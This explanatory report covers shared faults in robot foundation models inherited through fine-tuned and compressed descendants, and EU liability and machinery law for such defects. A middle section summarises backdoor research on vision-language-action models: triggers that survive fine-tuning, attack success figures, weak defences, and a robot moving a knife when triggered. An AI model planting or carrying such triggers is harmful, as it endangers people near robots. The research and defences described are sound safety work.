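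The extra training accounts for most of Ash-Droid's lead over the original on the MolmoSpaces benchmark. The full-size teacher scored 29.9%, within a point of Ash-Droid. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* (2026) says Multiverse also credits the training data for most of the improvement. On LIBERO-PRO, a compressed model without extra training on task variations scored 53.9%, and the original scored 53.7%.

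These similar scores don't show how many errors a compressed model inherits, and Multiverse ran all the tests itself, in simulation.

Compression can also add errors. Le Fil Robotique's *Ne courez pas avec des ciseaux* (2026) summarises a study of pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights. Pruned VLAs succeeded much less often and violated safety limits more often, although the researchers found a way to recover the lost performance. Multiverse's compression method may behave differently, but if it adds errors, two makers that choose Ash would share those as well as any weaknesses left over from π0.5.

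Multiverse applies the same compression technology to other companies' models. In April it released LittleLamb, a family of language models about half the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B (Multiverse Computing, 2026). If the compression tends to produce a particular kind of error, that error could appear in otherwise unrelated models.

Chip companies distribute π0.5 too. Qualcomm's *Pi0.5* offers files prepared for its own devices, and Intel's *Release Notes* describe a robot software kit that runs the model on Intel graphics processors. A maker could get a version of π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, Multiverse, Qualcomm or Intel, but all of these versions come from the same original model.

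### How many descendants are there?

No public register shows which robots run models derived from π0, π0.5, GR00T N, OpenVLA or SmolVLA. Hugging Face, where developers publish most open models, lists the models whose uploaders name a given checkpoint as their base, but those lists are a poor guide to how many robots share a weakness.

Hugging Face listings omit models that makers fine-tune and keep private, which probably include most commercial ones. Intel's kit, for instance, includes a script that converts the model on the user's own computer, so the result need not appear on Hugging Face. Uploaders can also repost a model without naming its origin. Someone has reposted, under another account and name, NVIDIA's (2026) model card for Cosmos 3.

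The lists can mislead in the other direction too, since a student's experiment counts as much as a model that runs 10,000 robots.

A count for GR00T would also leave out companies that use only NVIDIA's related models. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 open world foundation model for physical AI* names Agile Robots, Doosan Robotics, LG Electronics, Samsung and Skild AI as building on the open Cosmos models. Some of these companies may use Cosmos only to generate training data.

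### Who corrects the descendants?

Suppose Physical Intelligence found that π0.5 misjudges the distance to a glass, and published a corrected checkpoint. Ash would stay as it is until Multiverse repeated its training and compression. Robot makers would then have to fine-tune and test the new Ash, and owners would have to install the update. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that a given robot gets the correction is

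0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The training may not take long. NVIDIA's example command for fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 runs 2,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 64,000 examples counting repeats. Testing the new version on real robots probably costs more, and a maker whose robots seem to work has little reason to pay for it. Developers can be slow to adopt even free corrections. RoboTwin, for example, kept using an old version of PhysX after NVIDIA released one that nearly eliminated the basket error.

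The supplier may not know whom to warn, either. In its announcement of N1.7, NVIDIA invites people who build with the model to get in touch, but they don't have to. If a supplier deletes a dangerous checkpoint from Hugging Face, copies already downloaded keep working.

### Triggers hidden in a checkpoint

Someone who controls a checkpoint before makers download it could add a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, so that the model misbehaves when a certain object or pattern comes into view. The robot would work normally until, say, a blue mug appeared. If A and B both started from this checkpoint, an attacker could make both robots fail by putting blue mugs in the hospital and the hotel.

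This works only if the trigger survives the makers' fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested whether it does, using ordinary training data without any triggers for the fine-tuning. They measured

attack success = (1 − T / T₀) × (N / N₀)

where T and N are the tampered model's success rates with and without the trigger in view, and T₀ and N₀ are the same rates for an untampered model. The score is high only if the trigger ruins the robot's performance and the robot otherwise works about as well as normal. The table compares their trigger, INFUSE, with an earlier one called BadVLA.

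| Model and test, after fine-tuning | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The result on the real arm is weaker evidence than it appears from the 79.8% figure, because even the untampered model succeeded in only 29% of attempts. The tampered model succeeded in 28% without the trigger and about 5% with it.

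Researchers also disagree about how well BadVLA's trigger survives further fine-tuning. The original paper, *BadVLA* (2025), reports average attack success of 90.6% to 97.9% after fine-tuning. Excluding the task set on which the researchers had planted the trigger, the averages are 87.5% to 97.7%, still far above the 31.7% that Zhou and colleagues found for OpenVLA. Zhou and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on the attacker being able to influence the user's fine-tuning. The two teams may also have retrained different parts of the model. Either way, a maker can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a trigger.

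Simple defences did little against INFUSE. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them left attack success at 87.5% or higher, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules left it at 90.4%. Compression and noise did not remove BadVLA either.

More recent defences examine the model while it runs. *TrustVLA* (2026) is for users who have an open checkpoint that may contain a trigger like INFUSE or BadVLA. They need access to the model's internal signals and a few clean recordings from their own workplace, but they don't have to retrain the model. The defence is designed for triggers that occupy a small area of the image. Against others, such as a colour filter over the whole scene, it is meant only to detect a problem and stop the robot safely. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) instead tries to erase the trigger by reconstructing parts of the model's visual input.

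*TMT* (2026), which detects triggers in tasks it was not set up for, also demonstrates the danger of a hidden trigger on a real robot. Researchers told the robot to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant in view as the trigger, it picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace. A hidden trigger can therefore produce a specific dangerous movement, which attackers have found harder to achieve with printed patches.

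In all of these experiments, researchers planted the triggers themselves. A maker can reduce the risk by downloading checkpoints directly from the supplier and checking that the files match the ones the supplier published. That gives no protection if someone tampered with the model before the supplier released it, or if a company further down the lineage did.

### What outsiders can find and makers can change

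Most of what the public knows about shared errors in robot models comes from models with open weights. Researchers could download these models, which let them study the three that reached for a Coke can, the collisions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 with people, and the phantom arm.

Access to the weights also lets researchers investigate the cause of a fault. Le Fil Robotique's *Toutes les caractéristiques ne se valent pas* (2026) describes a fine-tuned VLA that puts alphabet soup in a basket on command but drops the soup off the table when the basket is five centimetres further left. To study how such models work, researchers at Case Western Reserve University took internal signals from one task and inserted them into the part of a model that generates movements. A customer who receives only the movements from a supplier's server couldn't do this.

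Outsiders can also check properties that matter for safety, such as speed. Le Fil Robotique's *VLA-HWBench* (2026) ran 18 open VLAs on two computers suitable for robots. Response times differed by a factor of up to 82 on NVIDIA's computer and 157 on AMD's, and the number of weights explained at most 15% of the variation. A small model therefore may not react quickly, but a maker can test this before selling the robot.

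The same access helps attackers. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers can develop patches on a public checkpoint. They can also make as many attempts as they like in private, whereas a supplier that runs a closed model on its own servers might notice thousands of strange requests.

Makers can change an open model as much as they like, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to change some parts far more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that the weights of the vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head and the part that processes joint readings. This suggests that A's and B's robots will differ more in how they move than in how they interpret a scene, so an inherited error about where a glass is could easily remain in both.

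However, the size of the change is only a rough guide to how far the robots have diverged, as the experiments with RoBERTa showed. Makers would have to compare their robots' actual failures to find out. Open weights at least let a third party do this, with the original model as a baseline.

### What a closed supplier can and can't do

Google DeepMind restricts its VLAs to selected partners, and the detailed success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 come from the company's own charts. Fewer people can look for faults, so a shared weakness may last longer. If the supplier gives every customer identical weights and allows no fine-tuning, they all share every error in the model. But partners can adapt some closed models, such as On-Device 2, to their own robots.

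A hidden trigger could be harder for customers to discover in a closed model. An employee or intruder at the supplier could plant one, and customers without access to the model's internal signals couldn't use a defence like TrustVLA, so they would depend on the supplier's own checks.

The supplier's main advantage is that it knows its customers. If A's robot knocks over a glass in March and B's does the same in June, the supplier can connect the two reports, warn its other customers and send out a corrected model. Waymo, which controls its whole fleet, installed its school-bus correction in about 3,000 cars in under two weeks. But central control spreads errors just as quickly, and an earlier update had introduced the school-bus error.

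Keeping weights private gives only limited protection from attacks developed on other models, because some adversarial patches, such as the one by Fu and colleagues, also work on models with different architectures. Whether that patch would work on Gemini Robotics is unknown.

Suppliers could narrow some of these differences without changing how they release their weights. An open supplier could ask commercial users to register for safety warnings, and a closed one could let independent researchers test its models. Either step could shorten the time that robots in a lineage share a defect, though neither would reduce the number of robots in that lineage.

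### Which kind of release leaves more sharing?

One way to measure sharing is the chance that two robots picked at random run models descended from the same checkpoint. With many robots, this is the sum of the squares of each lineage's share of the robots. The table gives the result for ten makers with equal numbers of robots.

| What makers would use without an open model | Sharing without it | Makers that switch to it | Sharing with it |
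|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models of their own | 10% | 6 | 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% |
| One closed model | 100% | 4 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% |

The same kind of release quadruples sharing in the first case and nearly halves it in the second. These figures treat all descendants of a checkpoint as equally alike, so they overstate error sharing among makers that retrain their models extensively. They are more accurate for makers that freeze the vision encoder and train only the action head.

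Open release should therefore lead to more sharing than closed release if one free model is good enough to replace many in-house ones and makers barely change how it perceives. The opposite should hold if a single closed supplier dominates and sends every customer the same weights. Several closed suppliers of similar size could lead to less sharing than one very popular open model, especially if companies like Multiverse keep producing new versions of that model under other names.

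The current market looks more like the first row of the table. Google DeepMind has only three named humanoid partners, so there is no dominant closed supplier for open models to take customers from, while NVIDIA's free models put pressure on start-ups that build their own. For now, open weights probably increase the number of robots built on the same foundation model. That would change if most makers were about to adopt Gemini Robotics and some chose a good open model instead.

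## Who is liable in the EU when the defect lies in the supplied model?

In the EU, a robot's maker is liable if a defect in the robot injures someone, even if the defect came from a model the maker bought. The injured person can usually claim from the model's supplier too, and fine-tuning the model does not automatically release either company from liability. The EU's safety rules for machines mostly deal with one product at a time and don't require anyone to check how many brands use the same model.

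In this example, makers A and B from earlier and a third maker, C, have all fine-tuned the same checkpoint, which misjudges the distance to a glass on a patterned tray. A's robot cuts a kitchen worker in a German hospital, B's cuts a guest in a Finnish hotel, and C's cuts a care-home resident in Hungary. Each country's own law is assumed to apply.

### Which robots do the new liability rules cover?

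The main law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products, which covers products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products. The cutoff presumably applies to each individual robot, so two identical robots sold a week apart could fall under different laws.

The model's release date may matter too. Suppose the supplier released the checkpoint in April 2026 and A sold its robot in January 2027. The new directive covers the robot, but the supplier could argue that its checkpoint is a separate product that reached the market under the old law. The supplier might do better under that law because it left the meaning of "product" uncertain, according to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). No court can have ruled on this argument yet.

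The 27 member states must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, including Germany and Finland, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Several governments planned to act in the autumn, so these figures are probably out of date. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts would have to apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

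### The model as a component

The directive's definition of a product includes software, and a component can be intangible, so a checkpoint inside a robot seems to count as a component. The articles don't mention model weights, so a supplier could argue that weights aren't covered. But a recital treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A planner that runs on the supplier's servers, as Google DeepMind's ER 2 can, also counts as a component if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions.

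A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide how often a hotel robot may knock over a glass before it counts as defective. An older model isn't defective just because a better one exists.

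The guest cut by B's robot may therefore have claims against both B and the model's supplier. B is liable for defects in the whole robot, including the components it built in. The supplier is liable if a defect in its model made the robot defective. The guest can collect the full amount from either, so if the damages are €50,000 and B is bankrupt, the supplier owes €50,000. If the supplier is based outside the EU, its EU importer or authorised representative is liable as well.

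The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover damage to the robot itself or to property used only for work. If the same error made a robot smash the hospital's laboratory equipment, or the hotel lost a week's business because B withdrew its robots, the hospital or hotel would have to rely on contracts and other national law.

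In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how to divide responsibility among the companies behind one AI system. Lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

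### How could an injured person prove it?

The guest has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult without access to the model. Once the claim is plausible, though, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so B couldn't hand over joint readings without explaining them.

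The choice of defendant affects what the guest can find out. B may know nothing about the accidents with A's and C's robots, while the supplier may have reports from all three makers. Suing the supplier as well could allow the guest to obtain those reports, although the court would have to consider A's and C's interest in keeping them confidential.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A robot that sweeps a glass off the counter into a guest probably meets the last condition. If the injury is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the guest needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut any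 of these presumptions.

An obvious malfunction shows that something was wrong with the robot, but the cause could be its camera or hand rather than the model. The guest can therefore claim more easily against B than against the supplier, and may never need to show that the model was to blame. B will need to show this to recover money from the supplier, but the directive's help with evidence is for people claiming compensation for their injuries, so B would have to rely on national procedure or its contract.

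The three injured people may also face different legal tests. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help the guest in Finland. But the directive generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

### What do fine-tuning and updates change?

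A can't escape the worker's claim by blaming the supplier, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce A's liability. The supplier, however, isn't liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, or was due to A's robot design or A's instructions. It would therefore try to show that A's fine-tuning created the error.

Accidents with three brands weaken that argument. If each maker's fine-tuning independently had a 1% chance of creating this error, all three would create it only once in a million cases. But the makers may not be independent. For example, they may all have followed a faulty fine-tuning guide from the supplier. A better test is to run the original checkpoint on the camera images from the accidents. If it misplaces the glass too, the error was probably there from the start. If it locates the glass correctly and A's version doesn't, the supplier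 has a much stronger defence.

Even then, the supplier may be liable. A manufacturer can't use the defence that a defect arose later if the defect is due to software or a substantial modification within its "control". The EU's definition of control includes authorising someone else to modify the product. Read literally, this means that a supplier that invites makers to fine-tune its model keeps control of their changes. The supplier would reply that the definition is aimed at companies that manage a finished product, not at those that license a component, and both readings seem arguable.

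Fine-tuning could also make A the legal manufacturer of the modified model, if the change is substantial and outside the supplier's control. A supplier that publishes fine-tuning instructions has presumably foreseen the change, which counts against calling it substantial. Whether A is the model's manufacturer would make little difference to the worker, since A is already liable for the whole robot.

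A maker also has control for as long as it can supply software updates. Suppose the supplier publishes a corrected checkpoint in March, C doesn't install it, and C's robot injures the resident in June. C can't argue that the robot met expectations when sold, because C failed to provide an update needed for safety. The supplier may still be liable for the old checkpoint, but C would probably recover less from the supplier. C would also be liable if the new checkpoint had introduced the error.

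Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product reached the market or while it was within the manufacturer's control. Published experiments on robots and glass would make this hard to show. Countries may abolish the defence in some circumstances. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it only for medicinal products. A and C could therefore try this defence but B could not, even though all three robots have the same defect.

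An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who could be liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. If the resident learned of the supplier's role only after four years, and could not reasonably have learned of it sooner, they might still have time to sue the supplier.

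### Who pays in the end?

Suppose A pays the worker €50,000. A can then seek a contribution from the supplier under national law. If a court holds the supplier 60% responsible because of the model, A recovers €30,000. Contracts may limit what A recovers, but not the worker's rights under the directive.

The directive expressly bars the robot maker from recovering compensation from the software supplier if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and the maker had agreed to waive its claim. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. This rule could protect a start-up, but not NVIDIA or Google. For larger suppliers, whether the maker can recover depends on the licence and on national contract law. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts settle who provides safety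 updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

These contracts could affect whether anyone corrects a shared error. Suppose correcting the glass problem would cost €1 million, and each of ten makers expects to pay €200,000 in damages because of it. A supplier that had to pay the whole €2 million would have good reason to correct the problem. If the licences leave the damages with the makers, none of them would spend €1 million alone to save €200,000, although they would all save money by sharing the cost equally.

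### What if the model was free?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software that a company gives away as part of its business can still be covered. NVIDIA gives away GR00T weights and sells the computers that run them, so its releases look commercial. A university team that publishes a research model probably falls outside the directive. The directive's articles don't define open-source software, so it is uncertain whether weights under a restrictive licence would qualify for the exclusion.

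If A builds a university's model into its robot, A is still liable for the whole robot, including the model. But the worker has one fewer defendant to sue, which matters if A is insolvent, and A can't use the directive to recover money from the university. The table shows who would probably be liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective.

| What runs the robot | Probably liable to the injured person |
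|---|---|
| A model licensed from a supplier | The robot maker and the supplier |
| A free model that a company releases as part of its business | The robot maker and the company |
| A compressed version of that free model, sold by another company | The robot maker, the company that compressed it and, if the defect was in the original, its developer |
| A model that a university releases outside any commercial activity | The robot maker alone |
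| A model that a reseller installs without the robot maker's consent | The reseller, if the change is substantial, and the model's commercial supplier |

### Who checks the robot before it goes on sale?

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including most robots, and applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, makers must use the older machinery directive, with no period in which they can choose between the two (DGUV, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*). The regulation excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, as well as many household appliances, so some research humanoids and home robots may not be covered.

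Makers can assess most machines themselves. But an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" performs a safety function, which is one that protects people from a risk. The maker can then have the body examine a sample design, approve the maker's quality system or check each machine. If the learned system is built into a robot, this requirement covers only that system, not the whole robot.

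A model that detects a person and stops the arm performs a safety function, but one that plans how to grasp a glass normally does not, even though a bad grasp can cut someone. A could therefore probably do its own assessment of the supplied VLA.

The rule may not cover every learned person detector either, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude detectors with fixed weights, or it could also include systems that acquired their behaviour through training. The narrower reading would exempt many of the safety systems that one would most want an outsider to test.

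The general safety requirements apply regardless of who does the assessment. Errors in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. After the experiments with printed patches, makers would find it hard to call such attacks unforeseeable. However, if current technology doesn't allow a maker to meet one of the regulation's objectives, the maker must come as close as possible.

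Harmonised technical standards may not cover all of this in time. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A breach of the mandatory requirements can also lead a court to presume that the robot was defective, which could help the injured worker.

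### What does the AI Act still add?

The AI Act's full rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the aim was to remove overlapping requirements, so that machinery with AI only has to meet its own sector's safety rules.

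The Commission must now add comparable requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until they apply, robots sold from 20 January 2027 must meet only the machinery regulation's existing requirements.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That is mostly right, but it leaves out Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers companies that build on each other's systems and which the EU's amendments strengthened. When a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The article also calls for a written agreement between the provider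 of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model.

These duties would suit A, B and C well, but Article 25 no longer applies to AI in machinery and isn't among the provisions the Commission must carry over. A supplier that knew its model misjudged glass might therefore have no duty under these rules to tell the three makers. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models might fill part of the gap, if a robot model is general enough to count as one.

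The requirements planned for 2028 will apply only to high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if, among other conditions, the machine needs an outside assessment because of risks to health and safety. A robot maker that can assess its own robot may therefore not have to meet the requirements.

### Does any rule look across brands?

If German inspectors find that A's robot is dangerous, the European Union's machinery regulation lets them require A to correct, withdraw or recall it, and A must take the necessary action throughout the EU. The inspectors must also inform other countries if the problem extends beyond Germany. But the order doesn't cover B's and C's robots. A must report a dangerous breach of the requirements to the authorities in countries where it sold the robot, but it doesn't have to tell B or C. The shared defect could therefore lead to three separate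 recalls, as Takata's airbags led to many.

Inspectors can ask companies who supplied them and whom they supplied over the past ten years, but only for products that the regulation covers. It covers software sold separately as a safety component but doesn't seem to cover an ordinary control model, so inspectors may be unable to use this power to find out which other makers received the checkpoint. Each robot must be able to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely. This might reveal the name of A's model, but not necessarily the checkpoint it derives from.

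The machinery regulation does require some information to be shared across brands. Notified bodies must tell each other about problems they find in similar machinery, so a body that rejected A's person detector could alert the one assessing B's. Member states must also report accident data every five years, but by category of machine, not by model. The amended AI Act excludes AI in machinery from the systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, which might otherwise have compared brands.

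The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, comes closer to what is needed. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If B discovered that a printed patch misled its robot, it would have to tell the supplier, which could then warn A and C. But the act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, so a robot's ordinary error in judging a glass would not count unless an attacker could make use of it.

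Liability claims may reveal a shared defect that inspections don't. The three injured people can all sue the same supplier, and national law may let one organisation bring claims for all of them. The Commission must set up a public database of final judgments from national appeal and supreme courts. The resident's lawyer might find the worker's case there, but probably years after the injuries.
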